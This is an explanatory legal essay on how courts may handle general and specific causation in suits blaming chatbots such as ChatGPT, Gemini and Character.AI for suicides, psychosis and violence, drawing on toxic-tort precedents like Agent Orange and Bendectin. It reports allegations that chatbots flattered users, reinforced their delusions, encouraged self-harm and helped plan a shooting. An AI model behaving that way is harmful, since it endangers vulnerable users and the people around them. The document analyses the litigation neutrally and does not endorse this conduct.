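# General and specific causation in lawsuits over harm from chatbots

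## The two causal questions and the lawsuits that raise them

A plaintiff in an American injury suit must usually prove both general and specific causation when it is not obvious that a product could have done the harm. General causation means that a product or exposure can cause a given kind of harm in people, and specific causation means that it did cause this plaintiff's harm. Judges developed the distinction in cases about chemicals and drugs. Since October 2024 it has mattered to a growing group of lawsuits against companies that make chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI's role-playing characters. The plaintiffs are users and bereaved families who blame long conversations with a chatbot for suicide, psychosis or killing.

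An older kind of case shows the difference. Suppose a man cleaned machine parts with benzene, a solvent, for fifteen years and then developed acute myeloid leukemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells. To establish general causation, his lawyers must show that benzene can cause this leukemia at doses like his. They rely on studies of other workers and laboratory research, and the man's own history matters mostly for establishing his dose. To establish specific causation, they must show that benzene caused his leukemia, even though people never exposed to benzene also get the disease and he may have had other risk factors, such as smoking or past chemotherapy. For this they rely on his work record and medical history. He can prove general causation and still lose on specific causation. He cannot prove specific causation without general causation, because benzene could not have caused his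 leukemia if it cannot cause the disease at doses like his.

In a lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide, general causation is the question of whether conversations with a chatbot can cause a suicide that would not otherwise have happened. Specific causation is the question of whether they did so in this user's case, since the user may have been depressed, bereaved or in treatment before using the chatbot.

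The evidence needed to prove general causation depends on how narrowly the parties define the question. An expert on benzene specifies a dose and a disease. A chatbot plaintiff also has to specify whether the claim concerns any chatbot or one model, whether the harm is suicide, delusions or violence, and whether the users were healthy or already ill. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs filed the memorandum that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). They wrote that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users." They also made a more modest claim, that confusing a chatbot with a therapist or close friend risks worsening an existing mental illness or contributing to a new one. The two claims call for different evidence. A plaintiff can recover for aggravation, the legal term for worsening or hastening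 a condition that a person already had.

### Legal and statistical terms

A plaintiff in a civil case must show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent. Scientists commonly want stronger evidence before they call an association real, and judges disagree about how much of that caution an expert witness must apply in court.

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. A harm can have several but-for causes, such as when it takes depression, a breakup and a chatbot conversation together to cause a death, so a plaintiff need not prove that the chatbot was the only cause. California, where most of the chatbot suits are pending, uses the substantial factor test, which requires a cause to contribute more than trivially to the harm. The two tests usually lead to the same result, because conduct is not ordinarily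 a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Proximate cause limits legal responsibility. A defendant whose conduct was a factual cause of harm may still avoid liability if the conduct was too remote from the harm or if another act superseded it. In a suicide or a shooting, the user's own act is the obvious candidate for a superseding act.

Two statistical terms recur in the evidence, relative risk and probability of causation. Relative risk is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of every 100,000 heavy chatbot users attempted suicide in a year, against 10 of every 100,000 comparable people who used no chatbot, the relative risk would be 2. Courts in chemical cases sometimes use relative risk to estimate the probability of causation, which is the chance that the exposure caused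 an exposed person's harm.

Confounding occurs when a third factor produces a misleading association between two others. Depression, for example, can keep a person awake at night talking to a chatbot, and it also raises the risk of suicide. Heavy users would then die by suicide more often than other people even if the conversations had no effect.

### Where causation enters each claim

The claims vary little from suit to suit. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, is typical. It claims design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence, and adds claims for unfair competition, wrongful death and "survival." Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation.

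In a design defect claim, the plaintiff has to tie the harm to the defect, not just to the product. The lawyers behind the November 2025 memorandum pointed to a memory that accumulates intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability, a design that keeps users talking, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong or unwell. So the relevant comparison is between what happened and what would have happened with a safer ChatGPT. A study that finds heavy users faring worse than people who use no chatbot is only indirect evidence for that comparison. A study that varies only the amount of sycophancy comes closer.

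For a failure-to-warn claim, the question is instead what the user, or a young user's parent, would have done after reading an adequate warning. A parent might have taken the phone away. It is harder to say how a warning would have affected an adult who already believed that the chatbot was revealing secret truths.

Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage caused by the breach itself. For example, if OpenAI tested a model too hastily but longer testing would have uncovered nothing, the haste did not cause the damage.

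A wrongful death claim compensates relatives for their own loss, so they must show that the company's conduct caused the death. A survival claim continues the lawsuit the dead person could have brought for injuries suffered before death. A jury could find that a chatbot reinforced a man's delusions for months but not be persuaded that it caused his suicide. His estate might then keep part of the survival claim even though his family lost the wrongful death claim.

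Courts have not settled whether strict liability applies, because they have usually treated software as a service rather than a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will likely be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

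### The stages at which courts test causation

At the pleading stage, before there is any evidence, the defendant asks the judge to throw the case out (by a motion to dismiss in federal court, or a demurrer in California's state courts). In deciding, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. A plaintiff who gives a believable account of how the chatbot's replies led to the death will therefore often get past this stage, but that is little evidence that the account is true.

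Discovery comes next. Each side demands documents and questions witnesses under oath. In a chatbot case, the parties exchange the complete chat logs, the medical records and the company's internal safety tests. In the November 2025 memorandum, lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight ChatGPT cases for trial would require deposing at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

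Jurors cannot judge from everyday experience whether a chatbot can induce psychosis, so plaintiffs need psychiatrists, epidemiologists or other specialists to testify that it can. The judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the opinion, a step called gatekeeping. Federal judges apply Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, and California judges apply the Sargon test, from a 2012 state Supreme Court decision. The same lawyers called Sargon challenges from both sides "virtually inevitable," because both liability and causation would involve expert testimony.

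Summary judgment comes soon after the dispute over expert testimony. The judge ends the case without trial if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the remaining evidence. If the judge has excluded the plaintiff's only expert on general causation, the plaintiff usually loses at this stage, however sympathetic the facts. Many chemical and drug cases end this way.

If the case reaches trial, a jury decides whether both kinds of causation are more likely than not. The trial judge or an appeals court can still overturn a verdict for the plaintiff if the proof was inadequate.

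### Coordinated proceedings and bellwether trials

When many people sue over the same product, courts often assign the cases to one judge for pretrial work. California calls this a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP. The federal counterpart is multidistrict litigation, or MDL. The cases remain separate lawsuits, each with its own plaintiff and damages.

Cases need not be alike to be coordinated. In a 1992 decision about 600 breast implant suits, a California appeals court approved coordination although the implants, manufacturers and injuries differed, and it said that coordination does not commit anyone to a single trial. One hearing can settle whether a chatbot can cause psychosis, because that question of general causation is the same in every case, but specific causation must still be decided case by case. A ruling against the plaintiffs' shared experts could therefore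 defeat all the cases together.

A bellwether trial is a trial of one representative case that lawyers use to help resolve many others. The verdict does not ordinarily bind the other plaintiffs, but it gives both sides an idea of what a jury will believe and what the remaining cases might be worth. The suits accusing social media companies of addicting young people work this way. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles cleared the first of thousands of such cases for juries, with three trials to begin in January 2026. Bellwethers raise specific causation quickly. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that, before a later round, the parties argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, a rival explanation for their distress.

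### The first suits: Garcia and Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), Garcia alleged that the company programmed its chatbots to pass as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let much of the case go forward, including product liability and negligence claims. Rinkerman notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) that such a ruling does not establish that the alleged facts are true or that the claims will succeed.

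In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled several lawsuits brought by families, including Garcia's, the best-known chatbot suit. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. The settlement ended Garcia's case without a decision on either general or specific causation.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit against OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They sued in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). This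 defense disputes specific causation, so OpenAI could win on it even if ChatGPT were capable of causing suicide in other people.

### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6, 2025, and the lawyers who filed them asked California's courts to coordinate all eight cases. The cases all concern GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time, and harm in or after April 2025. The memorandum supporting the request describes them as follows.

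| Case | User and age | Alleged harm | County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine, 16 | Death | San Francisco |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Death | San Francisco |
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Death | Los Angeles |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26 (32 in another passage) | Death | San Francisco |
| Fox | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | Death | Los Angeles |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
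| Madden | Hannah Madden, 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusional disorder | Los Angeles |

The lawyers also attributed each of the five deaths to "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal thoughts. Using the same wording makes it easier to argue that the cases share a common question, but whether each person had such a disorder must be determined from the individual records.

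Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco granted the request on February 3, 2026. OpenAI had supported it, and the Raines and one other plaintiff had opposed it. The proceeding is JCCP 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Published counts of the cases differ. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) lists ten in the initial batch. Murphy's list has twelve, the original eight and four later ones (First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray). He left out a thirteenth, Knowlton, because he had not received proper notice of it.

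Murphy also stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, the parties could not file discovery motions or continue litigating challenges to the complaints. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* later announced that the Judicial Council, which runs California's court system, had ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco.

### Two lawsuits over the Soelberg deaths

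On August 5, 2025, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. First County Bank's state suit, now part of the coordinated proceeding, is about her death. Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, in federal court in San Francisco on December 29, 2025, over his suicide.

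OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favor of the state case, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that his reasoning concerned the overlap between the two courts, not causation. Seeborg did observe that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ for self-harm and for harm to others. The same distinction applies to general causation, because evidence that a chatbot can push a delusional man toward suicide would not by itself show that it can push him toward killing someone else.

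Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, says on its case page that his mental health began to decline in 2018, with a divorce, unsafe drinking and suicidal acts, years before the conversations at issue. It argues that ChatGPT's replies aggravated his illness rather than caused it, by confirming and deepening delusions he was ready to believe. The case is now before Judge William Orrick, and the firm's timeline has no entry after Seeborg's ruling.

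### The filings of July and October 2026

A California man with bipolar disorder filed a suit in July 2026 that also centers on aggravation. He alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

The number of suits jumped in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen complaints filed against OpenAI in two days, eight of them by state attorneys general. One of the five private complaints is a proposed federal class action over the collection of children's data. The other four allege personal harm. James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib filed them in San Francisco on October 14, and their lawyers expect the cases to join JCCP 5431.

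In the Habib case, unlike Soelberg's, 15-year-old Mathias had no history of mental health problems, according to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering, and they say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone. A clean history removes some other explanations for a suicide but does not prove that a chatbot caused it, since people with no recorded illness also die by suicide. Hill and Works, who are recovering, allege that they developed psychosis after months of chatbot use.

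Other suits concern violence toward strangers. The widow of a man who died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. She was still contesting the motion in October 2026.

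### The suits over Google's Gemini

Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California on March 4, 2026, over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into escalating delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, Associated Press). The suit appears to be the first wrongful death case over Gemini. Google said in a statement that Gemini had made clear to Jonathan that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The last entry in the procedural table in AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026) is a first scheduling conference set for June 2, 2026.

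The newer Gemini case involves a survivor. The parents of a 13-year-old, called Emma in the complaint, sued on November 4, 2026, in Santa Clara County, California. Her lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that she began using Gemini heavily on a school laptop in December 2025, came to believe that she had several severe psychological disorders, and was close to suicide by the spring. They say she had no earlier mental illness. The case has moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

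As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a causation expert in a chatbot case, and no trial date in the pending suits appears to be public. When the lawyers in the ChatGPT cases asked for coordination in November 2025, they noted that no product liability case over a chatbot had gone to trial and that the California judge would be making evidentiary rulings without precedent to follow.

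## How toxic tort courts turned population risk into proof

When a car passenger breaks a leg in a collision, no expert has to testify that collisions can break legs. The injury follows at once, people know from everyday experience how a collision can break a bone, and usually nothing else could explain the fracture. This example comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005), a proposed final draft of a summary of injury law. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose restatements courts often follow. Comment c to section 28 of the draft explains why diseases from toxic substances need a different kind of proof.

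A disease caused by a toxic exposure may appear years later. Unexposed people usually get the same disease too, often for unknown reasons. A tumor seldom shows what caused it, so a doctor usually cannot tell whether a solvent caused a worker's cancer or the worker would have developed it anyway. Researchers therefore compare groups. If a disease is more common among exposed workers than among similar unexposed ones, and error and confounding do not explain the difference, they can conclude that the exposure causes the disease. But they still cannot tell which workers got sick because of the exposure. Courts separated general causation (whether an exposure can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused the plaintiff's disease) because group studies could settle only the first.

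For a few diseases, the diagnosis alone identifies the exposure and settles both general and specific causation. Lawyers call these signature diseases. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, occurs only in people who have breathed asbestos, and one type of vaginal cancer occurs almost only in women whose mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy.

### Agent Orange and the indeterminate plaintiff

Between 1965 and 1970 the American military sprayed Vietnam with Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with small amounts of the poison dioxin. In 1979, veterans began suing its manufacturers over their own cancers and other illnesses, and over birth defects in their children. The manufacturers settled with the veterans as a class for $180 million on May 7, 1984, the day jury selection was to begin.

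Jack Weinstein (1984), the federal judge who reviewed the settlement, had no doubt in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* that dioxin could seriously harm people, but he doubted that any veteran could prove it had harmed him. Birth defects, for example, were hard to attribute to the herbicide because serious defects occur in 2 to 3 percent of all births. According to a medical editorial that Weinstein quoted, between 50,000 and 150,000 children of Vietnam veterans would have had one even if the herbicide had no effect. A government study found no overall increase in birth defects among veterans' children. The Air Force compared 1,024 men who had flown the spraying missions with matched controls and found insufficient evidence of harm to their health. Weinstein considered that result inconclusive for ground troops because aircrews generally had showers and clean clothes after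 a mission, while a soldier in the jungle might have been drinking contaminated water.

Even a clearly positive study would not have solved what Weinstein called the problem of the indeterminate plaintiff. He imagined a population in which doctors would expect 1,000 cases of a cancer but find 1,100 after people used a product. The product has probably caused 100 cancers. Yet each of the 1,100 patients can show only a 9 percent chance (100 out of 1,100) of being one of the extra cases, so under the ordinary burden of proof none recovers anything.

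Weinstein contrasted this burden with the standard for regulation. A government may restrict a chemical on a small probability of harm because society has chosen to pay for caution, but a court may not make a defendant pay for a plaintiff's injury unless the defendant more likely than not caused it. Public benefits programs can also use the more lenient standard. The Los Angeles Times' *VA's Rules on Agent Orange Effects Voided* reports that in 1989 another federal judge ruled that the Veterans Administration had wrongly required proof that Agent Orange causes disease before paying health benefits, and that a significant statistical correlation was enough.

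Judges also disagreed about whether statistics alone could satisfy the burden of proof. Under a strict reading of that burden, a plaintiff needs some evidence particular to his own case, however high the statistical probability. Judge Weinstein preferred to let statistics suffice in mass-exposure cases. He reasoned that evidence about an individual is also probabilistic, and that victims of a mass exposure rarely have such evidence.

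The veterans who had left the class to sue on their own fared worse than those who settled. Weinstein (1985), in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*, ended the cases of 281 of them without a trial. He found that the population studies of veterans were the only useful evidence on causation and that they did not support the veterans' claims. He rejected the other evidence, largely extrapolations from animal research and industrial accidents, as speculation. A larger government study was not due until 1989, but he had already written in the settlement opinion that courts cannot wait indefinitely for long-term research and must decide on the evidence they have.

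### The formula for the probability of causation

Weinstein's 9 percent is an instance of a general formula. Write I₀ for the rate of a disease among unexposed people and I₁ for the rate among exposed people, so that the relative risk, RR, is I₁/I₀. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the exposed group would have had the rate I₀ without the exposure. The exposure therefore accounts for the difference, I₁ − I₀. As a share of all the cases in the exposed group, that is

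probability of causation = (I₁ − I₀)/I₁ = (RR − 1)/RR.

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by I₀. The table applies it to a disease that 6 of every 1,000 unexposed people develop.

| Relative risk | Cases per 1,000 exposed people | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 | 3 | 3/9, or 33% |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6/12, or 50% |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 12/18, or 67% |

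At a relative risk of exactly 2, an exposed patient's illness is as likely as not to be one that would not have occurred without the exposure. The "more likely than not" standard requires slightly more, which is why the rule is that a study must show more than a doubled risk.

To apply the result to one plaintiff, a court has to treat that person as a random draw from the exposed patients. This is reasonable if nothing known sets the plaintiff apart from the others. Any fact that does, such as a higher dose or the absence of another risk factor, changes the probability.

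### Bendectin and the doubling rule

The doubling rule took hold in lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took between 1957 and 1982. Parents sued its maker, Merrell Dow, over children born with incompletely developed limbs, fingers or toes. Such defects occur in roughly one birth in 1,000 whether or not the mother took the drug, and the published studies had concluded that Bendectin does not cause them. Judges wanted a way to keep these cases from juries that might side with an injured child against the evidence. In 1989 a federal appeals court held in *Brock v. Merrell Dow* that the family's case failed because it lacked statistically significant epidemiological proof. The American Law Institute regards that blanket requirement as the peak of judges' overreliance on scientific thresholds.

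In *Daubert*, the best-known Bendectin case, the Supreme Court set a new federal standard for expert testimony in 1993 and returned the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. There, Judge Alex Kozinski accepted in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995) that statistics can prove causation when nobody knows the mechanism. If 50 people get food poisoning on the same night and all they have in common is that they ate at the same restaurant, the restaurant's food is probably to blame, even if none is left to test.

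But California law, which governed the claim, required the families to show that Bendectin more likely than not caused the defects, not merely that it made them more likely. Kozinski put this requirement in terms of relative risk, holding that the drug had to have more than doubled the rate of defects, from one birth per 1,000 to more than two. None of the families' statistical experts said that it had. Most of their other experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" birth defects. Kozinski held that this opinion on general causation could not show what had caused these children's defects. One doctor blamed the drug in each child's case, but the court excluded his testimony because he gave no testable explanation of how he had ruled out other possible causes.

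Kozinski went too far in writing that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation." A relative risk of 1.8 gives a 44 percent probability of causation, which modest evidence about the individual could raise above 50 percent. He allowed for this in a footnote, using the example of a study that finds a relative risk of a birth defect of 1.5 for smokers and 1.8 for drinkers. A mother who smoked but never drank might compare smokers with nonsmokers among only the nondrinkers in the study, and find that smoking more than doubled the risk for women like her.

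The decision is relevant to the chatbot suits in California, although a federal court's reading of state law does not bind the state's judges. In 2015 a California appeals court endorsed the same threshold for statistical proof of specific causation, in a suit over the diabetes drug Actos. The plaintiff could meet it because users of the drug in the expert's studies had 2.54 to 6.97 times the usual risk of bladder cancer.

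The Supreme Court of Texas adopted the doubling rule in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* in 1997. Justice Priscilla Owen wrote that the evidence was legally insufficient to show that Bendectin caused Kelly Havner's birth defect. The court illustrated the rule with the rates in the table above, explaining that 9 cases per 1,000 users would be too few, while more than 12 might be enough. It admitted that such figures cannot show what caused one person's disease, but defended the rule as a compromise between the needs of the legal system and the limits of science. It also said that a relative risk of 2 was not a "litmus test," because a flawed study can produce a high figure and a drug can cause harm even when the figure is low.

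The same court later made the rule stricter. Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old man with a long history of heart disease, died, probably of a heart attack, after about 25 days on the painkiller Vioxx, and a jury found for his family. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, Justice Nathan Hecht (2011) overturned the verdict. He read *Havner* as requiring at least two sound studies, each showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk in people similar to the plaintiff. The family argued that their evidence came from randomized clinical trials, which are more reliable than the observational studies in *Havner*. Hecht agreed that trials are more reliable but applied the same threshold, because a reliable study can still find only a small increase in risk.

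Hecht also described the doubled risk as a threshold for general causation, which is hard to reconcile with *Havner*'s example. In that example, 9 cases instead of 6 counted as evidence that the drug could have caused the disease. If a relative risk of 1.5 is real, the drug causes a third of its users' cases, so it can cause the disease. The doubling argument concerns only the chance that the drug caused a particular user's case, so a court that requires a doubled risk for general causation sets the threshold too high.

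### Objections to the formula

The formula is based on the number of extra cases, but an exposure can do harm without adding many cases. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that the formula can therefore understate the probability that an exposure contributed to a person's disease.

The formula's error is clearest when an exposure hastens illness. Suppose that 10 members of a large group would fall ill each year without the exposure, and that the exposure makes each of them fall ill a year earlier, or on the day of exposure if they were due to fall ill within a year. After ten years, 110 people have fallen ill instead of 100. The relative risk is 1.1 and the formula gives 9 percent, although the exposure hastened all 110 illnesses. The error matters in court because hastening an illness counts as aggravation.

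Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a legal blog post, replies that researchers can calculate relative risk within set periods after the first exposure, which reveals part of what the ten-year total hides. In the example, 20 people fall ill in the first year instead of 10, so the relative risk for that year is 2. From the second year on, it is 1, because the cases that occur a year early are replaced by cases from the following year. The calculated probability that the exposure caused an illness in the fifth year would still be zero. Shorter periods help most when the harm comes soon after exposure.

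When two exposures act together, each can be a probable cause of the same disease. In the American Law Institute's illustration, a worker's asbestos exposure multiplies his risk of lung cancer by 5, his smoking multiplies it by 12, and the two together multiply it by 60. His risk is 5 times that of smokers who weren't exposed to asbestos, so the probability that asbestos was a cause of his cancer is 80 percent. His risk is also 12 times that of asbestos workers who don't smoke, so the probability that smoking was a cause is 92 percent. The probabilities add up to more than 100 percent because most lung cancers in people with both exposures would not have occurred if either exposure had been absent. The asbestos company therefore cannot escape liability by proving that the man's smoking was a cause.

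An exposure may also harm only people in whom another cause is already present, which makes the average risk misleading. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 people get a disease and that an exposure raises the rate to 50 in 1,000 among the tenth of the population with a certain trait, but has no effect on anyone else. The average rate among exposed people is then 14 in 1,000, so the relative risk is 1.4 and the probability of causation is 29 percent. The true probability is 80 percent for people with the trait and zero for everyone else.

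Defendants can answer that a plaintiff bears the burden of proof and must do more than assert membership in a sensitive group. Someone has to identify the trait and measure the risk among people who have it. That demand is fair where researchers could do this, as in Kozinski's example of the nondrinking smoker, but often nobody has studied the relevant group. The formula can also err in either side's favor for other reasons. The calculated probability is too high if confounding inflates the relative risk or if the plaintiff had a much smaller dose than the people in the study.

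Even when the arithmetic is right, the rule produces results that judges dislike. A company may injure thousands of people and pay none of them if its product raises the risk by 80 percent. If the product triples the risk, the company may have to pay every exposed person who falls ill, although a third of them would have fallen ill anyway. Kozinski conceded in a footnote that both outcomes are unfair and left the choice to the states. Weinstein wanted a company to pay for the total harm it had probably caused, with the money divided among everyone affected, but doubted that the legal system was ready to impose this without a settlement.

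Courts have also applied the rule to cases unlike those that produced it. The Supreme Court of Texas (2014) set aside a verdict for the Bostic family in a case about mesothelioma, a cancer closely tied to asbestos. According to the dissent, the family lost because it had not shown what level of exposure doubles the risk, even though science had established that low levels are enough to cause the disease.

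### When evidence about one person is enough

Proof that benzene caused one man's leukemia also proves that benzene can cause leukemia, so a plaintiff with strong enough evidence about a single case would logically need no other proof of causation. But such evidence is hard to get without first knowing what the exposure can do. Doctors often identify the cause of a patient's disease by listing the possible causes and ruling them in or out, a method called differential etiology, but they need a reason to list the exposure. And if most cases of a disease have no known cause, ruling out the known causes still leaves the unknown ones.

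The American Law Institute's draft treats general and specific causation as "devices to organize a court's analysis," useful mainly when the evidence consists of group studies. The plaintiff has to prove only that the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm, and when other kinds of evidence are available, the two questions may merge. The Supreme Court of Illinois went further in *Donaldson v. Central Illinois Public Service Co.* in 2002 and rejected the division.

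On this view, a fixed requirement of a doubled risk is usually inappropriate. A smaller increase may be enough for a plaintiff with no other risk factors, and a larger one may not be enough for a plaintiff with several. Most courts also don't insist on population studies, which are expensive and slow, and sometimes too few people have had the exposure. In a Wyoming case, a prescription error had given one patient 25 times the ordinary dose of a drug, and researchers could not have found a group of people with the same exposure to study. The main exception is a case like Bendectin, where a large body of research already indicates that the product doesn't cause the harm and other evidence has to overcome it.

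The draft also describes when a plaintiff does not need separate proof of general causation. The harm should be acute and follow soon after exposure, the biological mechanism should be well explained, and doctors should have ruled out the other known causes. It helps if the symptoms fade when the exposure stops and return when it resumes, as when a rash clears after a patient gives up a drug and reappears with the next dose. The plaintiff should also have a reasonable explanation for the lack of group studies, and no such studies should contradict the claim. Under the draft, these conditions apply in combination, so a suggestive sequence of events would not be enough alone.

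Anna Lilley brought an Agent Orange suit over the death of her husband John, a Vietnam veteran. Her expert, Dr. Carnow, attributed the death to dioxin. According to *Lessons from Woburn*, a critique of the ruling against her, he relied on evidence of exposure, a suggestive pattern of symptoms and timing, and research on people and animals that developed cancer after exposure to dioxin. Judge Weinstein dismissed the suit for lack of epidemiological support. The critique objects that he imposed a scientist's standard of proof on a question that a jury could have answered with its own sense of what is probable. The objection has some force, since the law does not require scientific certainty. But Lilley's case lacked the quick onset that makes individual evidence persuasive, and the existing studies of veterans did not support it.

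### How chatbot harm differs from chemical harm

Suicide and psychosis resemble the diseases in these cases. Both occur in people who have never used a chatbot, neither has a form that only a chatbot could produce, and both have many possible causes, which often act together. Chatbots are so widely used that some users would die by suicide every month even if chatbots had no effect, just as some veterans' children would have had birth defects without Agent Orange. The objections to the formula are especially strong here. A chatbot might be dangerous mainly to people who are already delusional, or might hasten a crisis that was coming anyway, and an average relative risk for all users could conceal either effect.

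Evidence of exposure is much better in chatbot cases. Government researchers had to estimate each veteran's contact with Agent Orange from his own recollection and from where and when he had served, and they warned that their index might not be valid. A complete chat log records the exact words the user and the chatbot wrote. The interval between exposure and harm is also shorter, often months and sometimes hours, so chatbot plaintiffs can more plausibly argue that their cases belong with the acute injuries for which courts have accepted individual evidence. They can also argue that population studies are missing because the product is new, but that argument will weaken as researchers and companies gather data on large numbers of users.

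Benzene is the same chemical for everyone exposed to it, but a chatbot's replies vary from user to user. One user may get help with homework while another reads that his neighbors are spying on him. A study of chatbot users in general would average the two together and might find almost no added risk, even if the second kind of conversation were very dangerous. A plaintiff can define the exposure more narrowly, as months of replies that confirm a delusion, but that leaves fewer people to study.

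The user also helps create the exposure, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. A worker's mood does not change the amount of benzene in the air, but someone who is becoming delusional will write different messages from someone who is well, and may get more dangerous replies as a result. This confounds any comparison between people who received such replies and people who did not.

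## The rules that decide which experts a jury may hear

Several hundred families sued the makers and sellers of acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, claiming that its use during pregnancy had caused their children's autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The two sides agreed to deal with general causation first and leave specific causation, the question of what caused a particular child's condition, for later. In December 2023 Judge Denise Cote, in *In re: Acetaminophen*, excluded all five of the families' experts on general causation. Every state requires some evidence of general causation in a medically complex product case, so the families' claims could not go to a jury without those experts. *Plaintiffs' Second Bite at the General Causation Apple Fares No Better*, an article by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the ruling led to the dismissal of about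 550 cases.

An appeals court reversed much of that ruling in July 2026, but the episode shows why lawyers fight so hard over experts. Rulings on experts are riskier for plaintiffs because they carry the burden of proof. A company that loses its expert can still argue that the plaintiff's expert is wrong, while a plaintiff who has no expert on causation usually loses before trial. Appeals courts also defer to the trial judge on these rulings and overturn them only for an abuse of discretion.

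### Federal law from Daubert to the 2023 amendment

Until 1993, many federal courts admitted evidence from a new scientific technique only if experts in the field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Daubert*, the Bendectin case that Judge Kozinski decided when it returned to the Ninth Circuit. Trial judges now had to assess for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable. The Court suggested that they consider

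- whether anyone can test the expert's theory, or has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- how often the method gives wrong answers;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

An expert does not have to satisfy every item, and some of them fit psychiatry or sociology poorly.

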